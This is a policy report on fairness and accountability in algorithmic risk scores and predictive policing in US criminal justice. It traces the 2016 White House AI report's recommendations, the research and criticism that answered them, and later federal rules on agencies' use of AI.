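A judge without a risk score still has to guess whether a defendant is dangerous. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, pointed out that officials have long made such judgments subjectively, and she did not see rejecting algorithms as an easy fix. The result of Kleinberg and colleagues also applies to people, so a judge whose risk estimates were perfectly calibrated would make unequal errors if base rates differed between groups, though nobody could see this without a record of the estimates.

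Chouldechova warned against giving up on data-driven tools "on the basis of negative headlines". She cited research, going back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, showing that statistical instruments tend to predict more accurately than professionals. Others had investigated racial bias in parole boards' decisions and in sentencing. Research on the federal courts' own tool also provides some support for her position. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp studied about 34,000 federal offenders and found higher average scores for black offenders, but concluded that bias did not explain the difference. Probation officers use that tool to decide how much supervision someone needs after release, so its record is weaker evidence about scores that keep people in jail.

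Accurate forecasts improve decisions only if judges read them correctly. In Broward County, 61 percent of men rated high risk were arrested again within two years, compared with 48 percent of women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but the county did not use it, so a judge who read the label the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the danger from women. The score for violence was even easier to misread, because only 20 percent of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent crime.

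The Computing Community Consortium's *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024) proposed replacing labels such as "high risk" or "8 out of 10" with a specific probability, such as a 7 percent chance of arrest for a violent felony before trial. People usually imagine a much higher figure when they see the label. The response also recommended that courts use AI only where it would make the justice system as a whole more accurate and fair, which requires measuring how well judges do without it.

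The Partnership on AI, which gathers views from the AI research community, was more doubtful. It listed ten requirements that jurisdictions should address before using risk assessment tools further, and judged that the tools largely failed to meet them. The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2019) suggested instead judging a tool by the net burden it places on a racial minority. This test has the advantage of including what happens to people after they are scored, but someone must still decide how to weigh a day in jail against a crime prevented.

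### Forecasting where crime will happen

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. The subcommittee relied on *Stuck in a Pattern*, an August 2016 report on the subject by the technology policy firm Upturn, but said only that the firm had questioned the fairness and efficacy of some tools. Upturn had surveyed the country's 50 largest police departments and some others that had considered the technology. At least 20 had used a predictive system, and at least 11 more were looking into one. Upturn found a policy governing the use of these systems only in Chicago.

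The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights and Tech Advocates Sound Alarm on Racial Bias* (2016) quoted Upturn's finding of "a trend of rapid, poorly informed adoption". It accompanied a joint statement of concern with 17 named signers, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP.

There was little evidence on whether the software reduced crime. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) described two field experiments with conflicting results. In one, software that chose small areas for extra patrols outperformed human analysts at both predicting and reducing crime, but the software's developers helped write the study. In the other, police who used forecasts for individual blocks did not reduce property crime more than police who used ordinary hotspot maps. That trial may have been too small to detect an effect, and some units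 may not have followed the programme.

Upturn and the civil rights groups worried that the software would learn from records of past policing and so send officers back to the same neighbourhoods. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this with drug crime records from Oakland, California, and a published algorithm from PredPol, one of the main vendors. According to The Markup (2021), they found that the software would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. PredPol answered that its algorithm used no data on race, though location can be a proxy for race.

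The Oakland study was a simulation, so no officer acted on its predictions. Patrols could make the imbalance grow, depending on how a department used the forecasts. For example, two neighbourhoods might have equal amounts of drug dealing and share ten patrols, each of which finds five offences a month wherever it goes. If six patrols start in the first neighbourhood and four in the second, the records show 30 offences in the first and 20 in the second. If the department divides its patrols in proportion to the records, the split stays at six to four. If it instead moves one patrol each month to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime, all ten are in the first after four months, and new records show no drug dealing in the second.

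The danger is greatest for offences that police discover themselves, such as drug offences. Burglary victims usually call the police regardless of where officers patrol, so burglary records depend less on past deployment. Oakland's drug records were therefore a hard test for the software, and the result may not apply to a department that forecasts only burglaries.

### Chicago's list

Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated the first version of the Chicago list. The model behind it estimated people's risk of being murdered, although the White House had described those on the list as likely to be involved in violent crime. The model used only two inputs, the number of times a person had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim and the number of indirect links to such victims through a shared associate. In March 2013 the police put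 426 people on the list and treated them as "persons of interest".

The department refused to choose people at random, so the researchers could not run a proper experiment. But its staff had left some people with high scores off the list, and the researchers used these people to build a comparison group. Among 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim, they gave the most weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, arrests and risk score.

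Over the following year, people on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. The city's homicide rate was already falling, and the list did not speed up the decline. Only 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims that year had been on the list.

People on the list were, however, 2.88 times as likely as those in the matched group to be arrested for a shooting, though only nine people on the list and five in the matched group were arrested for one. The police told the researchers that when a shooting occurred, officers looked at the list for possible suspects. This may have helped them solve some cases, but it also meant that they were using a forecast of who might be killed to look for suspects.

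John Hollywood, one of the RAND researchers, blamed the way the police carried out the programme more than the idea. The programme "just got lost" among other anti-crime efforts, he said in an interview that Fortune (2016) reported. His team's observations support him. District commanders received no specific instructions on what to do with the names, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of the 48 presentations the researchers watched at police management meetings. Most officers just made more contact with the people on it. The evaluation is strong evidence against handing out a list without a plan, but weaker evidence about whether a good forecast combined with useful help could save lives.

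The Illinois Institute of Technology, which built the model, later reported that a newer version made much better forecasts. Of the 400 people with the highest scores, 29 percent were involved in gun violence within 18 months.

The programme grew far beyond those 400. DNAinfo (2017) reported that by 2017 the police had scored 398,684 people on a scale from 0 to 500, and that about 1,400 of them scored 480 or more. Supporters said the list let officers concentrate on a small number of dangerous people instead of whole neighbourhoods. But Upturn found that almost 290,000 people, nearly three-quarters of those scored, were above the level at which the police said they would pay closer attention. The programme ended in 2019, according to the City of Chicago.

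## Transparency and the recommendations to federal agencies

Several speakers at the 2016 White House workshops wanted more transparency when public bodies such as the police use AI, and one speaker looked to administrative law for a model.

### Treating a machine like an agency

One workshop speaker compared the role of AI in public decisions to the way Congress delegates decisions to agencies, according to the National Science and Technology Council's subcommittee. Congress leaves many decisions to agencies because their staff know the subject. In return, an agency must give people due process, which usually means notice, reasons and a chance to object. It must also be reasonably open, submit to oversight, and decide only the matters that Congress gave it. Other speakers called for a similar theory of how to keep decisions accountable when officials delegate them to machines.

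The subcommittee did not develop the theory, but its practical meaning is fairly easy to work out. Suppose a benefits office uses software to look for fraud. Under the analogy, the office would tell a claimant that the software had flagged her and why. A person could overturn the result, and the office could not pass the score to the police for some other purpose. Delegating to the software would also need to be justified. An agency claims authority on the basis of its expertise, and the equivalent for software is tested accuracy.

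Giving reasons is the hard part. AI experts at the same workshops warned that advanced systems are inherently difficult to explain. A trained model may produce a score without any reason that a claimant could dispute, such as the rule a caseworker can usually point to when refusing a claim.

### Readable models and published designs

One of the subcommittee's answers was research on interpretable models, which let people see how a decision came about and question the assumptions behind it. In *Nature*, Crawford and Calo (2016), who had helped to organise the workshops, described a medical case that shows the benefit. A machine learning system predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most situations, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to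 intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as people who had needed further care. A doctor who could read the rule "asthma lowers the risk" would know at once that something was wrong.

The subcommittee also suggested that developers publish some or all of a system's technical details, so that outside analysts could rebuild it and study behaviour that testing alone might miss. A company that wants to protect its trade secrets could release only what the public needs to judge the risk of bias. The subcommittee did not say what that information would be.

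The companion research plan, published by the federal computing research programme NITRD, treats both explanation and fairness as unsolved problems. It calls for "accountability-by-design", meaning that researchers should learn to build systems whose decisions people can easily interpret and examine for bias. It also raises the question of how far designers can build in justice and fairness with current engineering techniques. Decision trees, which reach a result through a series of simple questions, are easy to interpret but "generally less accurate", according to the plan, while many of the newer methods are opaque. It proposes developing accurate systems whose results can also be explained. This was a sensible research goal, but it didn't help agencies choosing a system in 2016.

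Of the White House's AI publications that October, this plan has the clearest successors. The National Science and Technology Council updated it under President Trump with the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), and again under President Biden with the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*.

### What disclosure cannot prove

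Ed Felten, who co-chaired the subcommittee, also co-wrote, with six others, a law review article that is much more sceptical about publication. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argued that disclosing a system's source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

Disclosing source code is often insufficient because even experts struggle to predict from code what a program will do. With machine learning, the code may show only how the system learns, while the rule that decides people's cases comes from the data. Some systems update their rule after every decision, so any disclosure is out of date by the time anyone analyses it. A person who has read the published rule still cannot tell whether the agency used it in her case.

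Full disclosure can also do harm. If the tax authorities published the signs of evasion they look for, cheats would avoid those signs. Explaining a credit decision may mean revealing other people's financial records.

Disclosure is often unnecessary, in the view of Kroll and colleagues, because an agency can prove some things about a secret system. They concentrated on "procedural regularity", which means that the agency fixed its rule before it knew whom the rule would affect, and then applied the same rule to everyone. In outline, the proof works like this:

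1. The agency publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rule. This works like a sealed envelope, since nobody can read the rule but the agency cannot swap it for another one later.
2. If the rule involves chance, the agency draws its random numbers by a method that no interested party controls.
3. With each decision, the agency supplies a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical demonstration that the sealed rule, applied to that person's data, gives that result, and it reveals neither the rule nor the data.

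Their test case was the State Department's diversity visa lottery. An official could rerun an ordinary computerised lottery thousands of times until the people they favoured won. Publishing the code would not expose the fraud, because an honest lottery also gives a different result on every run. The three steps above would make this fraud detectable.

Procedural regularity matches one part of the agency analogy, the due process requirement that rules be general and not aimed at individuals. Kroll and colleagues acknowledged that it does not make a rule good. An employer could prove that it scored every applicant with the same model even if that model had learned to reject women. Kroll and colleagues also described techniques for limiting discrimination, but Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that such tools cannot guarantee the absence of bias, because its causes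 often lie in wider social processes and not in the code.

Kroll and colleagues also called black-box testing, which the subcommittee had recommended, the least powerful of the available methods, because a tester who can see the code knows better where to look for faults. This is true when the tester has a choice of methods, but a journalist or a rejected applicant often has no access to the code. ProPublica found the unequal error rates of the risk score COMPAS using only scores and court records.

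### Recommendations 16, 17 and 18

Recommendation 16 covers federal agencies that use AI to make consequential decisions about individuals or to support the people who make them, so it includes tools that only advise an official. These agencies should "take extra care" that their systems are effective and fair, and should rely on evidence from verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it works in the setting where it is used. For example, a bail-scoring tool could pass verification because it adds up points correctly, but fail validation because it predicts badly in a new county.

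The recommendation does not define fairness, so an agency cannot verify that a system is fair until someone writes a definition into the specification. The subcommittee also did not say which decisions count as consequential, how much care is "extra", or when agencies should finish. It assigned nobody to check compliance, although the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which can issue binding instructions to agencies, had a seat on the subcommittee. The recommendation provides no remedy for people harmed by a faulty system.

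Under Recommendation 17, federal agencies that give states and cities money for such systems should review their grant terms to ensure that any AI product bought with the money produces results "in a sufficiently transparent fashion" and is supported by evidence of efficacy and fairness. The subcommittee did not say to whom the results should be transparent, whether the vendor, the city or the agency should supply the evidence, or what should happen to a city that buys an untested product. Recommendation 16 has no matching transparency requirement, so the subcommittee asked for more openness from a city police department spending federal money than from a federal agency.

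In Recommendation 18, the subcommittee called on schools and universities to make ethics, along with related topics in security, privacy and safety, an integral part of courses on AI, computer science and data science. It wrote that ethics teaching helps practitioners understand their responsibilities, but that they also need the technical skill to act on good intentions.

### The critics and the case for a light approach

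Crawford and Calo's article appeared in the same week as the AI report. Their main complaint was that hospitals and courts were already using AI systems although there were "no agreed methods" to assess the lasting effects on people. If they were right, agencies following Recommendation 16 would have to rely on evidence that nobody yet knew how to produce in full. They also observed that methods for building values into a design usually assume the system will be built, so they are little help in deciding whether to build it. Recommendation 16 has the same limitation, since it applies to agencies that already use AI.

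They proposed a "social-systems analysis" of all the possible effects of a system on everyone involved. For a predictive policing tool, this might mean studying the history of the crime data, consulting residents and asking whether the police use similar techniques to predict misconduct by officers. These are good steps, but an analysis of all possible effects has no natural end, so an agency would need to know when it had done enough.

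Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’*, compared the AI report with reports from committees of the European Parliament and the British House of Commons. They thought the White House expected transparency to solve many ethical problems but recommended no specific methods for achieving it beyond voluntary industry standards and more research. They also criticized the AI report for calling for unbiased data without saying who has the authority to declare a data set unbiased. The second criticism is stronger, because the first overlooks the subcommittee's emphasis on testing, though the subcommittee's list of techniques was short and general.

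Cath and colleagues also warned that ethics training, though important, could become a way for governments to pass responsibility to companies and citizens. They thought self-regulation was too limited because it would favour industry's goals over other people's. They compared fitting AI into existing regulation to putting "new round pegs into old square holes". The European draft, by contrast, proposed a new agency for robotics and AI that would advise on rules and keep a register of smart robots.

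The subcommittee was cautious partly because those who answered the White House's request for comment had opposed broad new rules and wanted agencies to adapt existing ones where necessary. It also said that rules can raise costs and delay useful products, and it described AI as a young field that was still "as much art as science" in places. A detailed rule on fairness written in October 2016 might well have adopted a single measure just as statisticians were proving that the main measures conflict.

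But the commenters' chief example was the car, which already had a safety regulator and established tests, while a bail score had nothing comparable. Kroll and colleagues identified a further problem with vague instructions. Courts and agencies usually settle the details of an unclear law from Congress case by case, but when an agency turns an unclear instruction into software, a programmer settles them and the program applies that choice to everyone. The programmer is unlikely to know the policy well or to answer to voters for it. Kroll and colleagues suggested combining a broad standard with a few narrow rules about properties that a reviewer can check, and setting dates for reconsidering the software.

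### Federal rules since 2020

Agencies received their first binding instruction on the subject in December 2020, four years after the AI report, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13960. The order set out nine principles for AI in civilian agencies, including accuracy, accountability and respect for civil rights, and required agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Checking whether agencies follow Recommendation 16 requires knowing which systems exist, although an inventory alone does not make those systems fair.

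In October 2022 OSTP, the White House office that had organised the 2016 workshops, published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It called for protection against algorithmic discrimination, for notice and explanation, and for access to a human alternative. These protections are much closer to the agency analogy than anything in Recommendation 16, but the document was not binding.

OMB made many of these ideas mandatory in March 2024 with memo M-24-10. The memo defined "rights-impacting" AI roughly as a system whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. By December 1, 2024, agencies had to test such systems in realistic conditions, assess their effect on fairness and reduce any discrimination they found. They also had to notify people about adverse decisions and, where practicable, offer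 human review. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

The memo therefore supplied the definition, deadline, enforcement and remedy that Recommendation 16 lacked, but OMB may not have worked from the recommendation. The memo was based on two acts of Congress and an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, and by then many organisations had made similar proposals.

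President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in April OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21, which kept much of the earlier structure. Agencies must still test "high-impact" systems before use, write an impact assessment that considers civil rights, monitor the results and give people a route to human review or appeal where appropriate. They had until April 2026 to comply. But OMB dropped the separate duties to assess fairness between groups and reduce algorithmic discrimination. Under both memos, an agency's chief AI officer could waive requirements, so much of the enforcement depended on the agency that wanted to use the system.

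Later that April, in Executive Order 14281, the president told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the kind of unintended harm that had most concerned the subcommittee. An agency may still compare a system's errors across racial groups, but it now has less legal reason to do so.

### PATTERN, the federal prison risk tool

The federal government's most thorough check of one of its own risk scores came from a different source, the First Step Act of 2018. Under it, the Justice Department developed PATTERN, which sorts federal prisoners into four levels of risk. Prisoners at the two lowest levels can generally use credits from prison programmes to leave earlier, so a wrong score can keep someone in prison months longer.

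Congress was far more specific than the subcommittee had been. It required an annual public review comparing the reoffending rates of prisoners who have the same classification but belong to different demographic groups. If the review finds unwarranted disparities, the department must change the tool to reduce them. This standard is close to the kind of fairness that COMPAS's maker had defended, and it does not require equal false positive rates.

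In its December 2021 review, the department reported that PATTERN overpredicted general reoffending by many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white ones. For violent reoffending, it underpredicted the risk for some prisoners of colour. PATTERN is a points system, and the department had published the factors and the points, but researchers found the disparities only when they compared the scores with what prisoners did after release. This supports Kroll and colleagues' view that disclosure is often not enough, and shows the value of the outcome testing that Recommendation 16 had asked for in general terms.

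### Grants for predictive policing

Recommendation 17 fared worse. In April 2021 eight members of Congress asked the Justice Department how it funded and oversaw predictive policing, whether the programmes reduced crime, and whether the department tested them for bias (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2021).

The Justice Department replied nine months later. Gizmodo's *Justice Department Admits* quoted its statement that the office in charge "does not have specific records" of how many recipients had used the department's Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grants for predictive policing. These grants are the country's leading source of federal criminal justice funding. The office did identify five cities that had used them this way, with grants ranging from $12,805 to $774,808. One had bought a system to "identify targets for police intervention".

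The Byrne programme distributes most of its money by formula, so officials do not choose individual projects, and some of the money passes through states to local agencies. This helps to explain the missing records. It also means that a condition in the grant terms, as Recommendation 17 proposed, would have been one of the few ways to control what police bought. The department had a seat on the subcommittee that wrote the recommendation. More than five years later, it could not identify which grants had paid for the software, so it could hardly have checked the evidence behind each product.

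A smaller programme, the Smart Policing Initiative, had stricter terms. The department said researchers evaluated whether the initiative's projects worked and how they affected civil rights. These projects included predictive policing in Los Angeles, Chicago and Baton Rouge. But the initiative dates from 2009, so its terms are poor evidence that Recommendation 17 had any effect.

In January 2024 seven members of Congress asked the department to suspend grants that could pay for predictive policing. Their letter, which the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2024) published, stated that mounting evidence showed the technology did not reduce crime. That was too strong, given the conflicting field experiments. Their complaint about oversight was better founded. If the grants continued, they wanted the department to:

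- set standards of evidence, including tests of accuracy for different groups
- reject applications for products that did not meet them
- review how recipients used the systems, and cut off those that broke the rules
- keep a public record of every such grant

This is close to a detailed version of Recommendation 17, but the letter does not mention the AI report. The lawmakers relied on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which they said prohibits recipients of federal money from discriminating "even unintentionally".

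They also asked the Department of Justice to cover predictive policing in a study that President Biden had ordered. The department published *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* in December 2024, and a summary by the Council on Criminal Justice lists predictive policing and risk assessment among the report's four main subjects.

In December 2025 the department weakened the legal basis for the lawmakers' demands by removing the disparate impact provisions from its Title VI regulations. Those provisions had banned unintentional discrimination, which the statute itself did not cover under the Supreme Court's reading. A city whose software sends patrols mainly to Black neighbourhoods no longer breaks the regulations unless someone can show that it intended to discriminate.

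The department's research funding changed in a similar direction. In December 2024 the National Institute of Justice's *NIJ FY25 Research and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Criminal Justice Purposes* (2024) announced grants for studies meant to improve the "fairness, accuracy, and effectiveness" of criminal justice. By May 2026 the institute had reworded the goal. It dropped fairness, added "lawful decision-making", and kept accuracy and effectiveness.
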